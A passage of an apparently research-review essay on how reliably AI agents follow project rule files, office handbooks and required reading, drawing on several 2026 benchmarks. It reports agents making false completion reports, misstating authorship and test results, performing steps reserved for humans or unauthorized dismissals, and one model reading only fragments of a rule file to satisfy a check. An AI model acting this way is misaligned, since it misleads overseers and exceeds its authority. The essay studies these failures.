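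Other errors inflate measured compliance. When a commit contains nothing relevant to the instruction, 62.3% of the accepted scripts still report compliance. Voria and colleagues filter commits by file type to avoid this, but a commit that changes an unrelated Python file still counts as relevant to a rule about Python tests. They therefore call the measured non-compliance a lower bound on the true rate. Elsewhere they acknowledge that overly strict scripts have the opposite effect and that they can't quantify the net error, which seems safer than claiming a lower bound.

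The scripts check whole files, not just the changed lines, so an agent can fail because of a violation that was there before it started. There were also no comparison commits made without the instruction in the context file. Many projects ask for conventions that a model would follow anyway, and these rules still count as "always followed".

The 59.8% figure is therefore a rough estimate for one kind of instruction. It is also hard to date, because Voria and colleagues name the three products but don't give the models behind them or the dates of the commits.

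### Long policies in office work

Some context files point to a much longer document, as the example file does with docs/architecture.md. The closest large test of whether agents follow such documents comes from outside coding. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The experiment had no human baseline, so nobody knows how many tasks a trained employee would get entirely right.

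Each task takes place in a simulated company with its own files and, in nearly all cases, email and chat. The request is short and mundane, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The handbook is a PDF, Word or HTML file of 20 to 124 pages (median 37) that the agent has to find and open. Industry experts wrote ten base handbooks, and the task builders changed rules such as the approver or the spending limit for each task, so that a model couldn't rely on a version it had seen before.

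Programs grade the final state of the files and services against an average of 12.7 criteria per task, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. About 28% of the criteria check that the agent did not do something. For example, in a task about scheduling three exit interviews, the calendar must end with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus the three new ones. All models used the same harness, built on the open-source OpenHands toolkit, and attempted each task four times.

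The July 2026 results cover 30 configurations of 20 models. These are the best scores for some of them:

| Model | Runs that met every criterion |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% |
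| Grok 4.3 | 1.9% |

The top score was 21.9% when the benchmark came out in June, so Claude Fable 5 raised it by 14 points within about a month. The current best may well be higher. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page ranks later models, such as GPT 6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but those scores are for legal work, not compliance with a handbook.

More reasoning had little effect. Setting Claude Opus 4.8 to its maximum effort added 3.0 points, GPT-5.5 stayed at 21.5%, and GLM 5.2 lost 2.7 points. With 260 runs per configuration, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the runs are treated as independent, and more if one accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. These differences could easily be due to chance.

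### Four ways to fail with the handbook open

Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and describe four recurring patterns. They don't report how often each one occurred.

Agents sometimes follow a request they encounter in the environment instead of the handbook they were given. In one task, a university's handbook forbids starting an involuntary termination without written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who is not one of them sends an email ordering an immediate dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three of the runs that Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, describes in its launch post. It filed the ticket, told the IT department to revoke the employee's access, and announced the departure in the chat. In one of these runs, it searched for the authorization, found none, and went ahead anyway.

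Agents also carry out a check and then act against the result. A finance handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000, but the only approval for one $7,500 item came from the analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 found the analyst's approval message and looked up five user profiles to identify who had posted it. It then confused the analyst with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

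At other times the agent skips the check and proceeds as if it had passed. In one case, a pharmacy's handbook prohibited submitting a request to an insurer with lab results more than six months old. The results in the folder were one day too old, and the date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file.

The last pattern is a false final report, and nearly every failed run ended with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported that it had processed the pharmacy case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Surge AI's post lists a different third pattern, in which the agent has garbled details it read early by the end of the run, and its example is the analyst mix-up.

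Panavas and colleagues think the patterns have a common cause, which is that the model treats the handbook as one more retrieved source whose influence fades with distance. That may be true of some failures, but it doesn't fit the dismissal very well, because a model that searches for the authorization has not lost track of the rule. It had the rule and the relevant fact and still followed the email. A coding agent could fail the same way on "Ask before changing the database" if an issue in the project's tracker contained an instruction to add the column right away.

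### Why the figures differ

Strict scoring, which explains the gap between OctoBench's 86% and 28%, also lowers scores on the office tasks. If a run is allowed to miss one criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's score rises from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. Panavas and colleagues object to this allowance because the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval, and a company can't tolerate one such violation per job. Their objection is fair for an unauthorized dismissal, but less so for the wording of a subject line.

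The commit study doesn't report how many commits followed every instruction. Its 59.8% is a mean that gives each instruction equal weight. The study's data couldn't reliably measure full compliance, because its 18,594 checks amount to fewer than three per commit, while the average context file contained 24 candidate instructions. The 59.8% is best compared with OctoBench's 80 to 86%, although OctoBench averages over runs rather than instructions.

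Tasks built for testing differ from real work in ways that can raise or lower compliance. Ding and colleagues removed contradictions between sources and chose rules that were feasible and had a clear yes-or-no answer, which makes compliance easier. But for the system-prompt tasks, they collected rules that agents were known to break and paired them with requests that pressured agents to break them again. In real projects, a context file may be out of date or contradict itself, and a user may have told the agent to ignore a rule in a conversation that the commit doesn't record. This could partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied every AGENTS.md item in over 90% of its Kilo and Droid runs, while real commits by Claude Code complied with the average instruction only 52% of the time. Faulty scripts and older models might also have contributed to the difference.

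OctoBench and *HANDBOOK.md* also have no models in common, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 28.1% on OctoBench and Claude Opus 4.8's score of 21.9% on *HANDBOOK.md* don't show that the newer model follows instructions less reliably.

The kind of rule may matter most for mandated procedures. The commit study covers only rules that leave evidence in a commit, so the high figure for "build and run" excludes instructions like "run the linter". *HANDBOOK.md* grades only the final state, so an agent that skipped a required check but guessed the right outcome would pass. Only OctoBench scores the trace, which shows preparatory steps, but its single score combines them with rules about emoji and variable names. An agent's chance of reading docs/migrations.md before its first edit could therefore be well above or well below any of these averages.

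## Do agents open the files they are required to read?

Coding agents almost never look for a rule file that their prompt doesn't mention. They open a document far more often when the prompt points to it, but the rate varies widely between models. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of how often agents open a file when given a plain instruction such as "Read docs/architecture.md before editing any code". Putting a rule's text in the prompt removes the need to open a file, but agents still break many of the rules they receive this way.

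Suppose the example project requires every contributor to run the full test suite. The rule could be in CONTRIBUTING.md without being mentioned in AGENTS.md, AGENTS.md could include an instruction to read CONTRIBUTING.md, or AGENTS.md could contain the rule itself. Skipping the tests means something different in each case, because the agent may never have received the rule in the first but had it from the start in the last.

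### Rule files that nothing mentions

The best evidence on unmentioned files comes from RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark introduced in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, July 2026). It covers the four types of rule described earlier: bans on AI contributions (Refuse), disclosure of AI assistance (Disclose), required checks (Verify) and steps reserved for a human (Handoff).

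Yang and colleagues scanned about 16,200 recently closed issues for simple, self-contained defects. They kept only those where the repository already contained the exact text of the rule before the real fix. They selected 106 of the 257 qualifying issues, from 49 repositories, and rebuilt each repository without its later history so an agent couldn't find the fix there. The agent had to repair the defect, commit the change and fill in a pull-request description that already contained the project's template.

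Four agents attempted all 106 issues with the repository's instructions unchanged. For 19 issues, the rule was in a file that the harness loads automatically. For the other 87, agents had to find the rule themselves, and they opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Of the 248 violations, 242 occurred in runs where the agent never opened the file and six in runs where it did. If both counts cover the same runs, agents broke the rule in half of the 12 runs where they opened the file, though 12 runs are far too few for a reliable rate.

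Nobody had told the agents behind the 3.5% figure to read the policy. Their prompt asked only for a fix, so the figure doesn't measure disobedience. A human contributor would know to look for contribution guidelines without being told. Agents don't avoid documentation in general. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), an observational study of recorded sessions, found documentation activity in 238 of 380 Claude Code sessions (62.6%) and 16 of 43 Codex sessions (37.2%). The difference between the two products may come from the measurement, since one agent registered no events until the researchers parsed additional file paths. Agents presumably open documents that help with the task, and a contribution policy doesn't help with fixing a bug.

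### When the rule is already in the prompt

Yang and colleagues then repeated the 87 issues with two kinds of help in AGENTS.md, a reminder and a quotation. The reminder was one sentence requiring AI-assisted contributions to comply with the repository's AI contribution policy, without naming the policy file or describing the policy. The quotation was the exact rule. A one-line CLAUDE.md imported the same text for Claude Code.

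The table gives the share of valid runs that complied.

| Rule | Help given | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Disclose | None | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
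| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Verify | None | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Handoff | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most cells have 25 to 30 runs, so a change of one or two runs means little. The Handoff cells have only 9 or 10.

Quoting the rule produced a clear rise in disclosure for three of the four agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from disclosing in 11 of 30 runs to 23 of 30. The reminder had a smaller effect. It can help only if the agent looks up the policy or guesses what it contains, and agents seldom looked it up at that point. Most of the recorded policy reads came after a later feedback message had named the broken rule. GPT-5.5 may therefore have improved under the reminder by guessing correctly that an AI policy would ask for disclosure.

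Quoting the rule in the prompt hardly changed how often agents ran the required checks. No agent's count changed by more than two runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex still ran the checks in only 2 of 26 runs. The paper's abstract says that reminders and quotations improve verification, but in its results only feedback after the violation raised the rate. Yang and colleagues describe verification as closer to a fixed trait of each system. GPT-5.5 ran the checks 92% of the time with or without the rule, so its high score mostly reflects a habit that happens to match what projects want. A team that saw only the 92% could easily and wrongly conclude that the agent was following its instructions.

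One possible reason for the difference is effort. Disclosure takes one line in a description the agent is already writing, while verification takes extra tool calls and may produce failures that need more work. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Agents almost never obeyed the ban, even when it was quoted. Only GPT-5.5 declined on policy grounds, in 3 of its 30 runs. Unlike the other rules, a ban contradicts the user's request, and models tend to side with the user in such conflicts. In a test by Ding and colleagues, eight models followed the user over the project's documentation in 67 to 96% of cases. The scoring is also strict, because commits and a completed description count as a submission even though a person could still decide not to send them. An agent that prepared the patch and warned the user about the ban would fail, although it would arguably have behaved well.

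The Handoff result may be the most worrying. The agents carried out a step reserved for a human in all 37 valid runs, and in most of those runs the rule was probably already in their prompt. Handoff has no reminder or quotation rates, apparently because the other three rule types account for nearly all of the 87 issues that received this help. That would place most Handoff rules among the 19 already in an automatically loaded file. The sample is small, and Yang and colleagues note that zero out of nine is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about a third.

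### False claims about authorship and testing

Some agents included the required disclosure but misidentified themselves in it. In runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent signed the pull request as "Claude", "Anthropic Claude" or "Claude Code (claude-opus)". A script that only checked for a disclosure would have passed these runs. The benchmark failed them because its judge, a language model that had to cite evidence from the trace, could compare the signature with the agent's real vendor.

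The prompt may not have contained the model's name, leaving the model to guess. A harness can prevent wrong guesses by inserting the name. Guessing can't explain why some agents ticked a box in the template declaring that no AI had been used, since that is false whichever company made the model.

In the benchmark, agents also claimed that tests had passed when the command log contained no matching check. Yang and colleagues don't report how often any of these false claims occurred. Such claims matter because a ticked box is often a maintainer's only evidence of what happened before the submission, and here the agent ticks the box itself.

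### When the prompt points to a document

The example project's reading rule tells the agent to open two files but doesn't include their contents. The closest large body of evidence concerns skills, which the agent must also open to get the procedure. A skill's description only suggests that the document is relevant and leaves the model to decide whether to open it, so a direct order should lead agents to open the files more often.

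Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, 16 of them in software engineering, with three attempts at each. The task instructions never named a skill. Agents opened at least one of the task's skills in 46.4 to 99.2% of attempts, and the plain average of the 18 rates is about 73%. Some of the results:

| Model | Harness | Attempts that opened a skill | Solved, all attempts | Solved, when opened |
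|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92.0% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 83.9% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74.3% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 69.3% | 50.1% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 54.0% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
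| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 46.4% | 20.1% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck, since many attempts fail after the agent has opened it. That is reasonable if the aim is to solve the task. But if the skill contains a mandated procedure, an average opening rate of 73% means that the agent never sees the procedure in more than a quarter of runs. Checking only whether the task was solved would often miss this. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 opened no skill in 83 attempts, and the table implies that it still solved about 55% of them.

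The harness can make a large difference to how often agents open skills, even when they all have the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of attempts in Google's own Gemini CLI but in only 54% in OpenHands. But Claude Opus 4.7 opened skills slightly less often in Anthropic's own harness than in OpenHands.

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) found a much larger difference between models. It gave agents 83 skills for finding flaws in blockchain programs. GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same harness and skills, opened none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed near zero in other harnesses too, and the study concludes that whether agents open skills depends mainly on the model's capability. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened skills in 69% of its *SkillsBench* attempts, so it is able to open them. Something about the audits,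 the skills or the way the prompt presented them must also affect whether it does.

OctoBench also checks whether the agent follows a skill after opening it. For each skill task, Ding and colleagues wrote a request that should lead the agent to one particular skill. The checklist always covers whether the agent invoked a skill, whether it was the expected one, and whether the agent followed its workflow. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied every item about the skill document in 58.5% of runs and MiniMax M2.1 in 12.3%, although their overall per-item scores were less than two points apart. Models did better on rules from saved notes and from the harness's reminders.

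A run can't pass every item without invoking the skill, so these figures set a minimum for how often each agent invoked it. If the judges were right, Claude Opus 4.5 invoked the expected skill in at least 58% of runs and MiniMax M2.1 in at least 12%. The true rates could be higher, because an agent that opened the skill but skipped a step fails just like one that never opened it. MiniMax M2.1's minimum is so low that we learn almost nothing about its true rate.

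### What a direct instruction adds

The only measurement of how an explicit instruction to open a document affects agents seems to come from a company blog. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) compared ways of giving an agent the documentation for a new version of Next.js, Vercel's web framework. When the documentation was in a skill and the agent had no further instruction, it did not invoke the skill in 56% of cases. Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project first and invoke the skill before writing code, and the agent invoked it in more than 95% of cases.

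| Setup | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill, no instruction to use it | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

This is encouraging for the example project, whose reading rule is also a line in AGENTS.md that names what to open. The rise from about 44% to over 95% is too large to dismiss easily. But Vercel doesn't name the model, the harness or the number of cases. All the published pass rates fit 19 cases (10 of 19 is 53%, and 15 of 19 is 79%), so the rise from 79% to 100% may come from only four cases. The 56% doesn't fit 19, so it probably comes from a different set of runs. The post also doesn't report whether the agent invoked the skill before its first edit, as the instruction required.

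In the winning setup, Vercel put an 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md, a compressed list of file paths with an instruction to prefer the documentation over what the model had learned in training. The agent still had to open the files to read them. The perfect score therefore suggests that pointing to documents can work very well without putting their full text in the prompt, although the post includes no count of how many files the agent opened.

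### Has anyone tested "read this file first"?

There appears to be no published controlled experiment on whether agents read all of a required document before their first edit. Such an experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without a line naming the document, and record whether they did so.

*Before the First Edit?* (2026) is the closest study in subject. It examines when a coding agent receives guidance relative to its first change. The agent is advised but not required to inspect the project before editing. Each combination of task and policy has a single run, capped at eight actions and 90 seconds, and the paper describes the study as "not a randomized experiment of agent outcomes". The controlled part compares software gates on 13 specified actions, including successful edits by several routes, a rejected edit and a read-only action. That comparison is more relevant to tools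 that block an edit until a read has happened.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planned experiment, with 20,400 runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses, but no results have been published yet. The experiment will compare four levels of pressure: no instruction, "Use skills where relevant", "You must use available skills", and an order to use one skill by name. The last is close to a mandated read. Another part will direct the agent to a project document such as CONTRIBUTING.md and record whether the agent reads it before first invoking a skill. This could give the first controlled figures on whether agents open an ordinary file they are told to read.

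Lee and colleagues will revise their tasks and skills until Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 opens the right skill in 60 of 60 runs, so the baseline won't measure how often agents open skills in ordinary projects. Most conditions have only 10 runs per task and configuration, and two such conditions must differ by at least 40 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

Their paper also calculates that if an agent opens each of four skills independently with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four in only about 13% of runs. By the same reasoning, an agent that opened each of the example project's two documents 95% of the time would miss at least one in about 10% of runs.

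### Opening a file without using it

A recorded read may cover only a few lines of the file. One Claude Code user gives an anecdotal example in the post *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*. The user had set up a hook, a small program that the harness runs at fixed points, to make Claude reread a file of coding rules from time to time. The instruction required Claude to read the file in its first tool call and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md".

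Claude made the call and printed the sentence, but it used the tool's option to return only part of the file, requesting 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines over seven rereads. The user estimates that Claude left out four-fifths of the file, and noticed the omission only after Claude had broken one of the rules.

The user traced the habit to a moment when the hook fired twice in a row. Claude had read the whole file the first time, so a second read would have added nothing. The post replaces the actual coding rule with an invented one about a peanut allergy, and commenters objected that it shows no real harm and that skipping a pointless reread may even be sensible. When asked, Claude answered, "I optimized against the check, not against the thing the check exists to verify." That fits what happened, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

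*Skill Roulette* (Lee et al.) counts a partial read as an invocation, so all seven rereads would meet its definition. A stricter check would compare the number of lines the tool returned with the length of the file.

Checking that an agent read the whole document cannot detect whether it then misapplied it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) classified what went wrong in agents' runs and found that agents misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, missed a condition, or carried over an assumption that no longer held. The classification contains some errors, since the same label appears in 0.8% of the cases without skills, where there was no guidance to misapply. In the example project, an agent could read all of docs/migrations.md and apply a rule meant only for large tables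 to every table, and its trace would still show a complete read before the first edit.

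## Why do agents act before they have prepared?

Some coding agents edit code as soon as a run starts, while others spend most of their first ten steps reading. These habits are well documented, but their causes are much less certain. Common explanations are that training rewards finished tasks, that agents put the user's request ahead of project files, that they are instructed to keep going until the work is done, and that people pressure them. The training explanation is still a hypothesis. Experiments support the other three as causes of rule-breaking, but they mostly tested forbidden actions and missing approvals rather than editing before reading.

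### Reading first and patching first

The main study of how agents begin a task is *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026). It analyses 9,374 traces from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The traces come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and cover 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted every bug once. Each agent combines a model with a harness, and the models range from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5.

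A program labelled each step by what the agent did and how the environment responded, such as a clean edit, an edit that caused a syntax error, or a passing test. Mehtiyev and Assunção contrast "read-first" with "patch-first" openings but set no cut-off between them. They measured when the first edit came and how many of the first ten steps were edits, then compared both with the share of bugs each agent fixed.

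| Measure | Rank correlation with share of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Step of the first edit | +0.68 |
| Share of the first ten steps spent editing | −0.78 |
| Share of the whole run spent on validation, such as running tests | +0.50 |

A rank correlation of +1 means that the two orderings of the agents match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at step 0 and fixed 15% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average and fixed 78% or 79%, depending on the harness.

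Kimi K2 and GPT-4 each ran for 32 steps on the same bug. Kimi K2 browsed the code first, made several failed edits, and eventually got a passing test. GPT-4 edited at step 1 and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end.

Mehtiyev and Assunção plotted the step at which six of the agents made their first edit against the size of the correct patch. Each agent started editing at about the same step whatever the patch size. Claude 3 Opus started at step 0, and Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands at about step 9.5. The researchers conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy regardless of what the task demands.

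That conclusion seems too strong. The analysis covers only the first ten steps, and the late editors' averages are just below ten, so the cutoff may be capping them. An agent that read for 15 steps on easy bugs and 40 on hard ones could then score about ten on both. Patch size is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the same study, all 19 agents failed on 12 bugs that needed at most ten changes in one file. Every agent also took more steps in total on bugs that fewer agents solved, so agents do adapt in some ways. The finding is more convincing for the early editors, which could have waited longer within the first ten steps but did not.

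Some early edits may not be attempts at a fix. Oderinwale looked for the pair of actions that best distinguished each agent, and for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 it was creating a file and then editing it. The new file could well be a script to reproduce the bug, which is a form of preparation.

### More reading can be a sign of trouble

Oderinwale also found that passing runs had a higher ratio of browsing to other actions. But agents that read more don't always succeed more often. In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the repositories in SWE-bench Verified harder to understand without changing what the programs did. They routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, renamed the file that needed fixing and placed decoys near it, and moved constants into separate data files. All eight models they tested then read more files and fixed fewer bugs. On average, the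 number of files read rose from 4.8 to 13.2, and the share of bugs fixed fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

In the traces of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, one exploring action became more likely to lead to another and less likely to lead to an edit, which Li and colleagues call "exploration drift". *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case. An agent called Prometheus correctly worked out why a bug occurred, then read so much about the program's configuration that it hit a limit and never produced a patch.

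Comparisons of run length can mislead if they don't account for how hard each bug is. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same for each of their 19 agents. But when they compared different agents on the same bug, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Each agent's failed runs are longer on average because it takes longer on hard bugs and fails more of them.

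Agents with the same success rate can also work very differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had solve rates within one percentage point. All 60 pairs differed reliably on at least two of six measures of behaviour, which included the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring, and the number of test runs. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed in this way only 6.4% of the time.

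Their data also give a rough ratio of reads to edits for recent models. The last column below shows the share of actions that read files divided by the share that change files, on 110 tasks from spring 2026.

| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Actions per run | Reads per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Generic | High | 47.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Generic | High | 42.8 | 1.8 |
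| Claude Opus 4.8 | Generic | High | 33.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Generic | High | 47.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Generic | Medium | 24.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Generic | Medium | 24.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Generic | Extra high | 43.4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Generic | Medium | 12.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | Low | 31.3 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | Extra high | 54.4 | 1.6 |

There is no steady trend towards less reading. The ratio of reads to changes fell over three Claude Opus releases and then partly recovered, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the highest ratios despite making very few tool calls. But the ratio covers the whole run, so it can't show how much an agent read before its first edit. It also counts new test files and scripts as changes, and one shell command can print several files at once.

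Reasoning effort has a clearer effect, because it can be changed while the model and harness stay the same. Raising it from low to extra high for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code added about 23 actions per run, about 13 of which were exploring or reading. Some agents that act too soon may therefore be running at low effort.

### Does preparation itself raise success?

The correlations above can't show whether reading first helps agents fix bugs, because stronger models both read first and fix more bugs. If Claude 3 Opus had to read for ten steps before editing, it might still fix only 15% of them. Comparing runs where the same agent starts editing earlier or later on the same bug would remove this problem, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and bug. Badertdinov and Golubev have up to five runs per task, which would allow this comparison. Even then, an agent might read longer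 in one run because it was already confused.

A proper test would randomly vary how much the same model prepares on the same tasks, while keeping the total budget fixed. The closest experiment is Li and colleagues' test of a two-stage workflow called REPOANCHOR. In the first stage, the agent explores the repository and summarizes the relevant files and how they depend on each other. In the second, it receives the summary with the task and makes the change. All four models tested did better with this workflow than with the usual mix of reading and editing.

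This is evidence that preparation can help, though the tasks favoured it because they took place in the altered repositories, where a solution often depends on tracing links between files. Separating the stages also changes other things, since the agent must write down its findings and the second stage starts from a tidy summary. When Li and colleagues gave the agent a description of the alterations and the relevant links in a related test, GPT-5's success at repairing a broken import chain rose from 11% to 82%. So having the right information mattered a great deal, and the agent often didn't get it from reading alone.

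Agents usually find the right files for ordinary bugs. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that even among failed patches, 72 to 81% changed the correct files. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at 12 small bugs that no agent fixed. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten cases it misjudged where to make the change or how much to change. In one of these cases, a figure's resolution doubled each time someone saved and reloaded it. The correct fix changed three lines in the saving code, but the agent edited four files that control the display. A document like docs/architecture.md is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but Mehtiyev and Assunção didn't test whether one would have.

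### Training that rewards finished tasks

Developers can train an agent by letting it attempt many tasks and rewarding the runs whose final code passes the tests. Such a reward treats two runs with the same patch equally, even if only one of them read the required documents. Suppose an agent passes with probability p_read if it reads first and p_skip if it doesn't, and that training charges a cost c for the extra steps. Training then favours reading only if

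```
p_read − p_skip > c
```

When the tests don't check a document's rules, the left side is about zero, so even a small penalty for reading the document would push the agent towards skipping it. With no penalty, training would favour neither reading nor skipping, and the agent would keep its existing habit.

Agents can often pass tests without reading many files. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the original repositories, GPT-5 inspected one file for 53.8% of the bugs it fixed, and no more than three for 88.0%. A model trained on similar tasks could learn that a quick look is enough. This would fit the earlier finding that quoting a rule led most agents to disclose AI assistance more often but not to run more checks.

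Decent evidence suggests that procedural habits come largely from the model. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses, with prompts of 350 and 5,602 characters. It did almost the same amount of validation in both, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run. Its first edits came late, but this may be partly because both prompts asked it to explore before editing. Models can also pick up habits from each other. Oderinwale studied a model trained on the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that its pattern of actions was about twice as close to its teacher's as the patterns of other pairs of models were to each other.

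None of this shows that rewarding results causes premature action. Learning from a teacher's traces is a different kind of training, and the newer models in the leaderboard data edit later than the older ones. Developers have probably increased their use of result-based rewards over that period, so if these rewards simply made agents act sooner, the newer models should edit earlier. The leaderboard runs only show how agents read code, however, so result-based rewards could still lead agents to skip required policies that don't help with the task.

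*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the related idea that training models to be helpful, using people's ratings of their answers, may produce an "obedience bias" towards anyone who appears to be in charge. The paper doesn't compare models with and without that training, so this too is a hypothesis. Testing either idea would require two copies of one model that differ only in what training rewarded.

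### The user's request outranks the project's files

An agent might identify two documents it should read and still put the user's request first. Ding and colleagues studied such priorities with a separate set of 32 OctoBench tasks. Each task contains exactly one pair of contradictory instructions, which come from different sources, and is otherwise as consistent as possible. The trace shows which source the agent followed. In one of the three types of conflict, mentioned earlier, models mostly followed the user over the project's documentation.

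The 32 tasks are split between three types, so each result is based on only about eleven tasks per model. Following the user may also be correct, since a developer can usually override a project's conventions for one change. More importantly, "read docs/migrations.md before editing" doesn't contradict "add a phone number to the customer form". An agent can do both, so a preference for the user explains why agents skip the reading only if the model treats the extra step as competing with the request.

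*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence that the source of a rule matters. It contains 97 workplace scenarios, set in seven simulated organizations, in which the agent can complete the user's request only by breaking a rule, for example by sending a payment that still lacks a signature. In one version, the rule appears in an internal document that the task points to. In another, the user states it in the request. In both, the user has no authority to lift the rule and nobody who could approve an exception is available, so the agent should do what it can and report back.

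The experiment covered 12 open models and 13,968 runs. A program checked whether the agent had changed the protected item. The table shows the percentage of runs that broke the rule, with and without "persistence", a set of instructions to finish the task.

| Model | Rule in document | Rule in document, persistence | Rule from user | Rule from user, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
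| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Moving the rule from the request to a document raised violations from 4.7% to 32.2%, even without persistence. Violations rose for all 12 models, though six rarely broke rules in either version. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to agents favouring rules given through the instruction channel.

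This is probably part of the explanation, but the two versions also differ in how much work the agent has to do. The user's message names both the rule and the items it covers. In the document version, the agent has to learn from the procedure that payments need two signatures, and then notice in the payment tool that one is missing. Some violations could come from failing to connect these two pieces of information.

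A coding agent's context file falls between these two positions, because the harness loads it automatically. If the result carries over to coding, a rule in docs/migrations.md is much more likely to be missed than the same rule in AGENTS.md. The benchmark has no version with the rule in an automatically loaded file, so it doesn't measure how much that would help.

### Instructions to keep going until the work is done

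Many harnesses tell the model not to stop early. This prevents agents from handing back half-finished work, but it might also make them push past a rule that requires stopping. Lee and colleagues tested this by running each task with and without persistence, which had three parts:

- The harness kept its default instructions about completing tasks, which Lee and colleagues removed in the other condition.
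- The user's message ended with a sentence asking the agent to see the task through and not leave it unfinished.
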